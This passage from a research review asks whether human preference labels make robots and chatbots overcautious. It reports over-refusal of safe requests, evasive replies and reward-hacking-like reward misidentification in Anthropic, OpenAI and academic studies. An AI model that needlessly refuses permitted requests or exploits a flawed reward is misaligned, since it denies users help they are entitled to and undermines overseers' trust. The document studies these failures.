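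The baseline OmniVLA, which had no training on preferences, failed in a similar way in the open space. It had no collisions but completed only 24% of the route and never reached the goal. With the learned reward, it reached the goal in two of five runs and had one collision or intervention. This is the study's strongest evidence that a learned reward can make a hesitant robot bolder, although only two runs succeeded and the researchers do not say why the baseline failed.

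The comparisons also gave the reward model little information about stopping. None of the four paths was designed as a full stop, although a recorded path could have been one if the operator was waiting. The closest to a stop was the shorter path, which would mean driving more slowly if it took the same time as the recorded one. Seneviratne and colleagues do not report how often raters chose the shorter path, so it isn't clear whether the raters wanted slower robots.

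### A learned reward added to a hand-written one

An earlier study by the same group gives more mixed evidence. In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) asked people five questions about images from a robot's camera: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving poorly. The software used the answers to rank 25 combinations of speed and turning, then fitted a reward with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to rankings.

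The operator's action normally ranked first. If a rater reported danger or poor behaviour, the software ranked a corrective action first, typically a slower one with a sharp turn. Because nearly all the existing drives were successful, the researchers also added about 100 short recordings that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour if the robot had continued. They describe no similar set of recordings in which a robot waited needlessly. The procedure therefore gave the reward model more information about danger than about delay, although the question about speeding up could favour faster driving.

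The designers added the learned reward to two hand-written terms, one for distance from the goal and one for facing the right way, so the balance between safety and progress did not depend on the learned reward alone. They gave the learned reward a weight of one fifth. With the same human answers, a different weight could have made the robot more or less cautious.

The team tested policies and planners on a wheeled robot, with ten runs per setting. One set of policies used implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from recorded driving. The planner calculated a short path at each moment. Its original version detected obstacles with a laser scanner, and the other version used the learned reward and a camera.

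| Method | Outdoor crossing | Low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, hand-written reward | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Q-learning, learned reward | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Planner, laser scanner | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Planner, learned reward | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With Q-learning, the learned reward raised the number of successful runs from 6 to 25 out of 30. With the planner, the total stayed at 18, as more runs succeeded in the hallway, where the laser scanner did not detect the glass walls, and slightly fewer succeeded in the other two settings. In those two, the planner's average path also became 16% and 13% longer.

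The longer paths seem to result from caution. In low light, the planner with the learned reward kept a large distance from pedestrians, even when it then had to turn back towards the goal. However, it also no longer had its laser scanner, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the human answers. Policies trained by Q-learning on the same reward took more direct paths and often passed closer to pedestrians, so the distance kept depended on the algorithm that used the reward.

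Seneviratne and colleagues report the clearest result against the view that there is no bias. They compared their trained policies with human operators on five images. In every image, the person drove faster or turned more sharply, while the policies tended to choose more conservative actions. But policies trained on the hand-written reward were also more conservative than the operators, so the human answers cannot be the only cause. Both kinds of policy learned from recorded driving with the same algorithms, and a policy that averages several reasonable actions may choose a moderate speed and a gentle turn.

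Seneviratne and colleagues also suggest that the operators could see things outside the camera's view, such as a clear path to one side. In one image, the operator turned sharply left, possibly into oncoming traffic, and the policies' milder choice looked more sensible from the camera's position. In another, the operator turned through a dense group of pedestrians, while the policies went left and came slightly closer to the vehicle lanes. The policies avoided one risk by accepting another, so it is hard to call their choice more or less cautious than the operator's.

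Five selected images also can't show how often the policies were slower. The study reports no travel times or speeds for the real runs. It reports path lengths but averages them over successful and failed runs, so an early crash can count as a short path.

### When drivers take over

People in a self-driving car can take over to brake when it is too bold or accelerate when it is too timid. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), some of them from the carmaker Li Auto, used these takeovers to find situations where driving style matters. They sorted the takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative".

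The classes support the claim that people object to both faults. But the study does not give the number of takeovers in each class, so it cannot show which complaint is more common. Even with those numbers, takeovers could undercount timidity, because a passenger has to act at once when a car is about to hit something but can put up with a car that waits too long.

Li and colleagues trained their model, TrajHF, only on the aggressive style. They used 3,835 of their 4,489 short recordings of aggressive driving for training. For each situation, the model proposed eight paths, and each path scored higher the closer it came to the human driver's path. The score gave equal weight to the average distance between the two paths and the distance between their end points.

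Training made the model's plans bolder. In one example, the original model planned to follow people ahead of it in its lane, while the trained model planned to pass them in the opposite lane. In another, the trained model planned to overtake a slow vehicle instead of staying behind it. Five professional annotators compared the two models' plans in 199 situations, without knowing which model had produced which. In 75% of cases, they judged that the trained model's plan matched the aggressive style at least as well as the original's. A version trained by plain imitation of the same recordings reached 65%.

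This shows that human feedback can push a driving model towards speed as well as away from danger. But the researchers set the direction by choosing the recordings, so the result does not show what ordinary passengers would have preferred. The 75% also includes ties, and the researchers picked the 199 situations because the original model departed from the desired style in them. The annotators judged four-second plans, not completed journeys, so the study cannot show whether passengers would have arrived sooner or had more accidents.

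TrajHF also did not fit a reward model to comparisons. Its reward was based on a plan's distance from a human example, and people compared plans only to evaluate the result. It is therefore evidence that human examples can make a car bolder, but not that a Bradley-Terry model would weigh boldness and safety correctly. Li and colleagues did not train a model on the conservative style, so they did not test whether the method is as effective at making a car more cautious.

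### Turning takeovers into preferences

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, converted people's takeovers of a simulated car into preferences. A person watched the car drive, with dots on the screen showing where it would go in the next second, and took control with a gamepad if they expected a crash or another failure. The software recorded that they preferred their own action to the car's, both at that moment and in the next four predicted situations.

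Training raised the probability of the preferred actions relative to the rejected ones, and also made the policy imitate the person's driving. The method used no reward model, so the unknown constant could not affect the result. After 10,000 steps of driving, about 2,900 of them under human control, the policy completed 90% of the route on average and reached the destination in 76% of test runs. The best rival method completed 71% and reached the destination in 46% of runs. The human driver completed 98% and reached it in 95%.

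The method therefore produced a car that usually kept going, even though the display drew attention to crashes. A one-second forecast can show that the car is about to hit something, but not that it is about to spend a minute behind a parked van. If people take over only to prevent crashes, none of the preferences will come from situations where the car was too slow. Imitation may have made up for this, because the policy could also learn how to make progress from the human driving.

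Cai and colleagues ran further tests with a program in place of the person. The program took over if it predicted that the car would crash or leave the road, or if the car's average speed was too low, so it corrected overcautious driving as well as dangerous driving. The table shows the results when the researchers removed parts of the training.

| Training with the program as the expert | Route completed | Destination reached |
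|---|---|---|
| Preferences and imitation | 92% | 81% |
| Imitation only | 72% | 42% |
| Preferences only | 31% | 4% |

Adding preferences to imitation greatly improved progress, as the view that there is no general bias would predict when corrections can go both ways. With preferences but no imitation, the car got less than a third of the way. Cai and colleagues explain that imitation keeps the policy from straying too far from the expert's driving. They do not report whether the cars trained without it crashed or stood still, so the poor result could reflect either recklessness or excessive caution.

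The comparison does not isolate the speed rule either, because all three versions used it. The study reports no average speeds or halts. In one example, the trained car steered more smoothly and kept a more consistent speed near obstacles than a car trained by a rival method, but a consistent speed can be fast or slow.

### When the majority wants a slow robot

A learned reward can be too cautious for one task because it contains what people wanted in another. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied simulated people who agreed about safety but wanted different things otherwise. They modelled each person's reward as

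$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

where $z$ stands for the person's own aims. The shared part subtracts a large penalty for unsafe behaviour and is 0 otherwise. Lin and Brown prove that if the penalty is large enough, a single reward fitted to unlimited comparisons from everyone will rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

The fitted reward also contains the personal part, and a large enough majority can determine the reward's whole ranking. With ten possible trajectories, the proof guarantees this for any group that supplies more than 90% of the comparisons. If there are only two groups and one supplies ten times as much data as the other, its share is about 91%, which is just enough. The guarantee can require a larger share when there are more trajectories, but a majority can distort the reward without controlling every ranking.

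In one simulated task, the majority preferred a target speed of 0 to a target speed of 5 and supplied ten times as much data as the others. Everyone wanted the robot to stay out of forbidden areas. The learned reward correctly scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it gave too much reward to trajectories that matched the majority's speed preference. Fast trajectories could be just as safe, so this excess did not come from fear of harm.

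Suppose engineers reuse such a reward to keep a robot safe in a new job that requires speed. They could combine the two rewards as

$$r' = (1-\omega)\, r_{\text{new}} + \omega\, \hat r$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ rewards the new job, $\hat r$ is the learned reward, and $\omega$ sets the balance between them. If moving earns 1 point per step in the new job, and the learned reward gives 1 point per step for standing still, the robot stops when $\omega$ is above 0.5. If the learned reward gives 4 points for standing still, the robot stops when $\omega$ is above 0.2. (The points are invented.) Since the Bradley-Terry formula gives a larger score gap when raters agree more often, the designer cannot choose a safe value of $\omega$ without checking the scale of the learned reward.

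A majority that wanted speed would cause the opposite error. In another of Lin and Brown's tasks, the majority wanted a simulated runner to go forwards rather than backwards, and the learned reward for going forwards was too high. The direction of the error depends on who supplies the comparisons, as we would expect if there were no general bias. A robot can still be consistently too slow if most of the data comes from slow tasks.

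Lin and Brown propose learning a set of safe skills from the comparisons, then training a second policy to choose among them using only the reward for the new task. They report that, in simulations, this method greatly reduced unsafe behaviour compared with training on the task reward alone, and performed the task comparably to methods with access to the true safety signal. If this holds outside simulation, designers could use old comparisons to teach safety without also teaching the old raters' preferred speed.

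### Giving safety extra weight on purpose

Designers can also make safety count for more than the votes alone would justify. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare clips from a car-racing game and say whether safety was the reason for their choice. Unsafe behaviour included driving onto the grass and, in a harder version of the game, hitting potholes and other cars.

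In the scheme they describe, an ordinary preference counts as a 75% vote for the chosen clip, while one based on safety counts as a 100% vote. A 75% vote corresponds to a score gap of about 1.10, but no finite gap corresponds to a 100% vote, so fitting keeps widening the gap until some other part of the training limits it. A person who finds a slight slip onto the grass only a little worse than a slow lap would therefore change the reward much more by giving safety as the reason.

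In tests with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the reasons could make driving significantly safer, or improve the kind of safety a user had asked for. They also warn that performance or other kinds of safety may suffer. A car trained on both the choices and the reasons may drive more cautiously than one trained on the choices alone, but its designers can reduce the effect by lowering the weight on safety.

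## Whether human labels cause needless refusals in language models

A language model, like a robot, can stop too readily. It builds its answer, a trajectory, piece by piece, and a refusal ends that trajectory without doing the task. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should have answered. A standard example is "How can I kill a Python process?", which only asks how to close a program.

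The unknown constant in the reward that can make a robot quit cannot cause refusals in a chatbot, because a chatbot's reward model scores the whole answer once. If training on these scores makes a chatbot refuse too often, the reward model must have scored refusals too high relative to helpful answers to the same requests.

A robot that stops may block a doorway, depending on where it is, but a refusal such as "I can't help with that" fits almost any request. A reward model can learn to reward the sentence itself, and a language model can produce it without understanding the request.

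### Anthropic's first assistants

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how human labels led to needless refusals at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers collected two sets of comparisons. For the first, crowdworkers asked a language model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. For the second, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two. Training then treated the less harmful answer as the better one.

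Many of Bai and colleagues' early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had focused too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and learning to give it is easier than learning to be helpful because the model only has to recognise harmful requests.

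The crowdworkers' task partly explains this. They could choose a refusal without thinking it was a good answer, because they only had to judge which answer was more harmful, and an answer that attempts the task usually is. This is a simple case of label asymmetry. The crowdworkers were also trying to provoke harm and had no use for the answer, so a refusal didn't inconvenience them.

Bai and colleagues would have preferred a reply that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. A model could not learn this well from their data, because each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, which left few good replies in the later turns. The team also discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. Since a curt refusal and a thoughtful explanation are about equally harmless, this may have removed many of the pairs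 that could have helped a model distinguish them.

Reward models trained mainly on one set of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other. For example, one trained mostly on harm comparisons tended to score the less helpful answer to an ordinary request higher. Larger reward models did better on both sets and were less sensitive to the mix. To partly remedy the problem, the team used a larger share of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. This didn't change the crowdworkers' votes, so the votes alone cannot have determined how often the assistant refused.

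Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a blunter explanation in *Constitutional AI*, which said that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. The earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and a single objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. The two explanations are compatible, because crowdworkers who are asked about harm have no reason to mark down an evasive answer. But they suggest different remedies, since rewording the question will not help much if crowdworkers simply like evasive answers.

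There is some evidence that labelers reward evasion less when their instructions discourage it. When crowdworkers compared the finished models for *Constitutional AI*, they were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Bai and colleagues say this is why an assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness did not have a bigger lead in harmlessness over one trained only to be helpful. They inferred this from their results and did not run an experiment that varied the instruction.

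As a remedy, the team replaced the crowdworkers who judged harm with a language model that followed about ten written principles, while people continued to judge helpfulness. The team also trained the assistant on answers that the assistant itself had criticised and rewritten. Crowdworkers preferred this assistant to ones trained on human harm labels, and it explained its objections instead of dodging the request. But the judge, the criteria and the example answers changed together, so we can't credit the improvement to removing human raters.

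### Human safety labels against written rules

Two years later, a team at OpenAI put numbers on the problem. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, trained a large model in three ways:

- The first version learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, none of which involved unsafe requests.
- The second learned from the same data plus human safety labels. For each safety-related request, annotators collected four answers and rated them from 1 to 7. A perfect refusal of an unsafe request earned 7, and an answer with forbidden content earned 1.
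- The third used the helpfulness reward model plus a score based on written rules.

For the rules, a second language model acted as a grader. It estimated the probability that simple statements were true of an answer, for example that it contains an apology, criticises the user or complies with the request. The total reward for an answer $c$ to a request $p$ was

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

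where $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's estimates and $w_i$ is its weight. The software chose the weights so that answers that followed the company's policy outscored answers that did not. The policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and it also listed related requests that the model should answer, such as classifying a hateful text. If the model refused one of those during training, the rules lowered its reward directly.

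To test the models, members of the team judged their answers to 283 requests that deserved an answer and 70 that deserved a refusal, without knowing which model had written which answer. They measured $S$, the percentage of answers without forbidden content, and $U$, the percentage of safe requests that the model did not refuse. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

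| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

By this measure, the model trained on human safety labels did worse than the model with no safety training. It never produced forbidden content, but it refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the model trained with rules. The three models ranked in the same order on an automated test with more requests, scoring 91.1 with human labels, 92.1 with no safety training and 94.4 with rules.

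However, the combined score favors the model trained only to be helpful, because four-fifths of the test requests were safe. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, that model avoided forbidden content only 69% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the model with human safety labels and 96% for the one with rules. The size of the over-refusal problem also depends on the test. On 198 safe requests from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions containing alarming words, the model with human labels refused only 4.5%, or about nine requests.

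The combined score also gives safety and helpfulness equal weight, which not everyone would do. Someone who considers an unsafe answer 20 times as bad as a needless refusal could reasonably choose the model with human labels. Its caution is excessive only to people who mind the extra refusals more than they value the difference in safety.

### Labels, instructions and missing comparisons

All three models learned from human comparisons of helpfulness. The one that learned only from these comparisons refused fewer than 2% of safe requests, so human comparisons as such do not cause over-refusal. The refusal rate rose to 15% with the addition of safety data, which made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data.

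Mu and colleagues warn that annotators rely on personal biases when their instructions are vague, and that this can make a model overly cautious. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. But vague instructions don't obviously explain the 15%, because these annotators had detailed guidelines and had labelled similar requests for several months.

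A first attempt with the human safety labels did far worse, producing a model that refused every safe request in the test. The cause of this failure is better understood. The researchers had told annotators to collect varied answers but had not said how many should be refusals, and only a third of the safe requests came with a refusal that an annotator had ranked low. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones.

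Suppose each example supplies one comparison and a reward model ignores the request. Refusals win 75% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives them a lead of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, even when someone asks how to close a program. A real reward model does take the request into account, and the one in the study gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers, which was still enough for the policy to learn to refuse everything.

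This could happen without any annotator favouring needless refusals, because the data contained too few comparisons that would have counted against them. The team repaired the data by replacing one of the poorer answers to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. The model trained on the repaired data scored 91.7. Its remaining refusals could come from gaps that the repair did not fill or from the annotators' own judgements, and the results do not separate the two.

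The comparison with the rules can't isolate the effect of the human labels either, because several things changed at once. The model trained with rules learned from different example answers, which a language model wrote. Automatic labels determined which requests it should refuse, and human labels agreed with only 85% of those marked safe. Most importantly, the rules affected the reward directly, while the annotators' ratings were first used to train a reward model. Mu and colleagues consider that extra step a major weakness of human labels. To test the labels alone, a researcher would have to rank one set of answers twice, once using annotators and once using the rules, and train the same kind of reward model on each ranking.

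Further runs with smaller models show that needless refusals can arise even when training uses the rules instead of human safety labels. The trained model refused more safe requests when a weaker language model did the grading. Changing the ratio of unsafe to safe requests in training also shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal, even with the same grader. The rules could also reduce excess caution that a reward model had already learned. Adding them to the reward model fitted to human safety labels reduced over-refusals by 16%, and adding them to one fitted to outdated safety labels reduced them by 10%.

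### What users want and what reward models favour

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared the preferences of users with those of reward models. They asked 480 people to imagine sending requests to a chatbot for a stated reason and to rate the replies, eight per person. One request was for classic jokes. In the harmless version, the user was collecting them for a coffee-table book, and in the malicious version, the user wanted jokes that could be turned against certain groups. The reply could be:

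- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that suggests something else, such as classic comedy films
- partial help, which gives general information without specifics and without openly refusing
- full help, in this case an actual joke.

People liked full help best, whatever the user's motive. Of the other four replies, they preferred partial help, which lowered ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The best predictor of their ratings was whether the reply matched what they thought the chatbot should do. The user's motive had almost no effect.

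The researchers then scored the same five kinds of reply with five widely used reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Partial help often scored lowest among the four kinds that withhold a full answer. When the request came with a malicious motive, several of the reward models ranked flat refusal first. The researchers think this partly explains why the nine language models they tested rarely offered partial help.

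The evidence is mixed on whether reward models are more cautious than their users. A flat refusal may be right when someone states a malicious aim. The participants were role-playing and bore none of the harm, so their preference for full help in those cases is a poor standard for safety. When the motive was harmless, most of the reward models shifted towards full and partial help. Two of them ranked full help first for requests that looked dangerous on the surface, whatever the motive.

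In the joke example, the chatbot's partial help was to discuss the role of humour in human culture, without telling a joke or admitting that it was withholding one. Anthropic's researchers would probably have called this evasive. A reward model that scores such a response below an honest refusal may be penalising vagueness rather than favouring caution.

The study also does not show where the disagreement between users and reward models begins, because Zheng and colleagues did not compare the reward models' scores with the labels used to train them. The raters who produced those labels may have wanted refusals, or the reward models may have learned something the raters never intended. Raters could also differ from users because a refusal leaves the user with an unsolved problem, while the rater just moves on to the next pair.

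### Stricter labels from more consistent raters

Teams often try to improve their labels by removing unreliable raters, but this could make a chatbot more cautious. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. They looked for raters who gave very different scores to requests with nearly the same meaning. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

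The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed the inconsistent raters, average harm scores rose, and the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Careless or undecided raters therefore made the labels in this data set more lenient, so they were not the source of strict labels.

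Part of this pattern may come from the scale. Raters who consider almost everything very harmful give scores near 100, so their scores cannot differ much, while raters who use the middle of the scale have more room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters would then favour people with strict views, whether or not they judge more carefully.

The effect on refusals is also uncertain. These raters judged the harm of requests and did not compare answers. Someone who considers a request harmful can still prefer an explanation to a flat refusal. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would improve a reward model. If removing them led to more refusals, the cause would be the choice of whose labels to keep, as with the checks that excluded participants in the delivery-van experiments.

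### When a confident answer beats an honest one

If people's labels favoured caution in general, reward models should also give high scores to an honest "I don't know". In Anthropic's first study, they sometimes did the opposite. Bai and colleagues tested a reward model on pairs of answers designed so that one was better. In the worst failure, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other answer is fluent but contains mistakes, including the claim that a candidate needs at least 250 electoral votes (the correct number is 270). The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher.

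The reward model made two other errors with the same high confidence, and in both it again rated a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. People wrote the answers in the election example, but the reward model was trained only on answers written by language models, so the unfamiliar style may have caused that error. Three errors are also too few to show how common the problem is. But the crowdworkers had a similar weakness. They often preferred answers with broken web links, even though their instructions said that lying isn't helpful.

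Raters reward what they can see, which could explain how the same crowdworkers can train a chatbot to be both too bold about facts and too timid about sensitive subjects. A confident answer looks helpful, and the crowdworkers were not expected to check many facts, so they did not penalize its mistakes. Crowdworkers looking for harm would notice instructions for a robbery at once. The difference between asking about helpfulness and asking about harm would explain both tendencies, whereas an overall dislike of risk would not.

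### Refusals in 2026

Human comparisons are only one possible cause of needless refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces some of them to the example answers that developers use to teach safety. These examples typically open with a stock apology and then explain why the request is harmful. In the experiments, the apology led models to react to words such as "shoot" instead of the meaning of the request, so a question about where to shoot a good photo could trigger a refusal. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. This mistake can arise without human comparisons because the model learns it by imitating the examples.

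It is also unclear how much human comparisons influence current chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues maintain that preference data is still central to safety training, but they accept that its role may shrink as developers turn to synthetic data and to tasks whose answers a program can check. In both *Constitutional AI* and the OpenAI study, language models replaced people in rating harm, while people still rated helpfulness. If a company trains its chatbot this way, needless refusals are more likely to come from the written rules, the grader or the example answers than from human judgements of harm. The cause is therefore hard to infer from a finished chatbot's high refusal rate alone.

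Language models that work as agents, using tools over many steps, are more like the robots. They can give up halfway through a task as well as refuse it at the start. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models and other automated judges can pick the better of two agent trajectories. The test counts refusing a harmless request as a fault, as well as giving up too early after a tool returns an error. However, it does not score either fault separately, and none of its four categories covers agents that ask the user needless questions.

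In the safety category, the most common fault among the rejected trajectories was complying with an unsafe request. A judge that always scored refusals higher might therefore still do fairly well, and its bias towards stopping could go unnoticed. The category also has only 51 pairs. Conventional reward models chose the better trajectory in 49% to 59% of them, and language models acting as judges did so in 41% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

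In the errors that Wang and colleagues describe, judges favoured activity more than caution. They often marked down agents that answered directly and rewarded ones that used tools unnecessarily. They also gave credit for repeating a failed step unchanged. An agent trained on such judgements might keep acting when it ought to stop. But these results are weak evidence about human raters, because a panel of language models chose the correct answers for the test, people checked 291 of the pairs, and many of the judges were general-purpose language models.

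## How to tell cautious raters from a faulty learned reward

A robot that halts at every crossing looks the same whether timid raters or a badly fitted reward made it halt. The explanations disagree on three points:

- whether the labels favour slow behaviour more than the raters would if they saw and weighed everything that matters
- whether the fitted reward favours slow behaviour more than the labels do
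- whether the resulting caution costs the people concerned more than it is worth to them.

Counting halts does not show whether the caution comes from the raters or from a faulty learned reward. To find out, a researcher has to change one stage of the process while keeping the others fixed. Several existing tests do this, although none was designed to study caution.

### Raters who follow a known reward

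To test the fitting method alone, a researcher can replace people with a program that judges clips by a reward the researcher wrote. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a standard set of such simulated raters. Their general formula is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta S_A}}{e^{\beta S_A}+e^{\beta S_B}}, \qquad S=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a clip, $\beta$ sets how consistent the rater is, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes the last steps of a clip count most. One rater is perfect and always picks the clip with the higher total. The others each have one peculiarity:

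- The noisy rater often errs when two clips are close.
- The mistaken rater flips 10% of its answers at random.
- The skipping rater discards a pair if both clips are poor.
- The tie-calling rater declares a draw if the totals are similar.
- The short-sighted rater has a $\gamma$ of 0.9.

Lee and colleagues tried two learning algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well with correct labels but often did badly with labels from the noisy and mistaken raters. But on the four-legged walking task, the raters that skipped comparisons or called ties were more useful than the perfect rater.

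None of these raters treats harm differently from delay, but short-sightedness can still bias a rater towards or away from caution. Suppose a bump loses the robot 10 points and each step of waiting loses it 1. If the bump comes 20 steps before the end of the clip, the short-sighted rater counts it as only 1.2 points, while two steps of waiting at the very end count as 1.9, so this rater prefers the robot that bumped someone to the one that waited. If the waiting comes first and the bump last, the error favours caution.

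*B-Pref* measures average reward, so a robot that halts and one that falls over can get the same score. To study caution, a researcher would write a reward with separate penalties for delay and collisions, train one robot on it directly and another on the simulated raters' labels, and count how often each halts. If the second robot halts more, the extra halts come from the learning process. The researcher could then add a rater that gives each delay a fifth of its true penalty, to see how strongly a known bias in the labels affects the robot. Lee and colleagues compared only clips of equal length, so the pairs should also include clips that end early, to determine the unknown constant.

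Replacing human raters with a program also removes their ordinary mistakes. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human labels led to worse play than synthetic ones, partly because people mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Errors at that rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Simulated raters should therefore make about as many mistakes as the people they replace. Otherwise, a researcher may attribute the effects of mislabelling to the human raters' caution.

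Simulated raters can also differ in boldness. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) uses two raters in a highway simulation, one that drives faster and crashes more, and another that covers about 6% less distance and changes lanes less than a quarter as often. With either rater, the proposed method matched the desired performance better than the methods it was compared with. These raters corrected the car's actions instead of comparing clips, but the same design would suit comparisons. An unbiased learner should produce a car that drives boldly or carefully to match its rater. Tung and colleagues nearly ran this test with their simulated prospect-theory raters, but did not count stops.

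### Training a second policy on the same reward

Engineers usually judge a learned reward by the policy they trained alongside it. That policy learned while the reward model was still changing, so its good behaviour may not come from the final reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze the finished reward and trained new policies on it from random starting points. They used synthetic labels, so they could score every policy on the true reward.

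One of McKinney and colleagues' tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. They varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. With more training, the first policy did better, but new policies trained from scratch on the learned reward did worse. They suspect that the longer training filled the data with clips of good running, so the reward model learned little about poor running, which is all an untrained policy can do.

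Another task had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, with a reward for staying in one of them. The first policy rarely left that room, so the labels barely covered the other. When McKinney and colleagues fitted a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the first one, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. The reward model had given high scores to places with few labels. Averaging five reward models prevented these failures. The result may not carry over to harder tasks. In a third, smaller grid, the extra training did no harm.

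The same test could help with a robot that halts. If every new policy halts too, the finished reward probably scores halting too high. If only some halt, the labels probably don't settle the value of halting, and whether a policy halts is down to chance. If none halts, the first robot's training went wrong and its reward may be sound. The opposite problem can go unnoticed when a robot moves well. Its recent clips contain no halts, so a new robot that begins by standing still may get no useful signal to start moving.

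A researcher cannot tell by retraining whether a bad reward came from cautious raters or a faulty fit, because either can produce a reward that makes every new robot halt. To find out, the researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure with labels from a known reward.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Another common check is how often the reward model correctly predicts labels that were not used to train it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a reward can pass this check and still lead to very poor behaviour. The study used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a program generated 52,326 labels from the true reward.

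One policy was then trained on the learned reward and another on the true reward. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Score under the learned reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 against 3.4 | 10% against 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 against 124.0 | 60% against 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 against 10.3 | 1% against 97% |

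The learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score in all three tasks. The training algorithm had therefore worked correctly, and the reward was faulty.

In nearly all recordings of the feeding task, the robot approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give a higher score the further the spoon moved in that direction, when it should have rewarded getting closer to the mouth. The two almost always went together in the recordings, but the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast-moving arms had earned slightly more reward in the recordings, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

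Missing information caused similar failures. In separate runs of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it could not. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the task was still possible. Tien and colleagues also used several of the simulated raters from *B-Pref*. Reward models trained on the noisy and skipping raters' comparisons were at least as accurate on new pairs as those trained on a perfect rater's, but they led to far worse policies.

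### How slowness could pass for safety

If the fast robots in the recordings are also the clumsy ones, a reward model could likewise mistake slowness for safety and still pass the accuracy check. This is an inference, because Tien and colleagues did not study navigation. Suppose engineers record 100 clips:

| | No bump | Bump |
|---|---|---|
| Slow robot | 45 | 5 |
| Fast robot | 5 | 45 |

Suppose raters care only about bumps and always prefer the clip without one. A reward model uses only speed, scores slower robots higher and picks at random when the speeds are equal. In 2,500 of the possible pairs, exactly one robot bumps someone. The model ranks 2,025 of these pairs correctly and 25 incorrectly, and it gets half of the other 450 right by chance, so its accuracy is 90%. Its accuracy on new clips from the same robots would be about the same.

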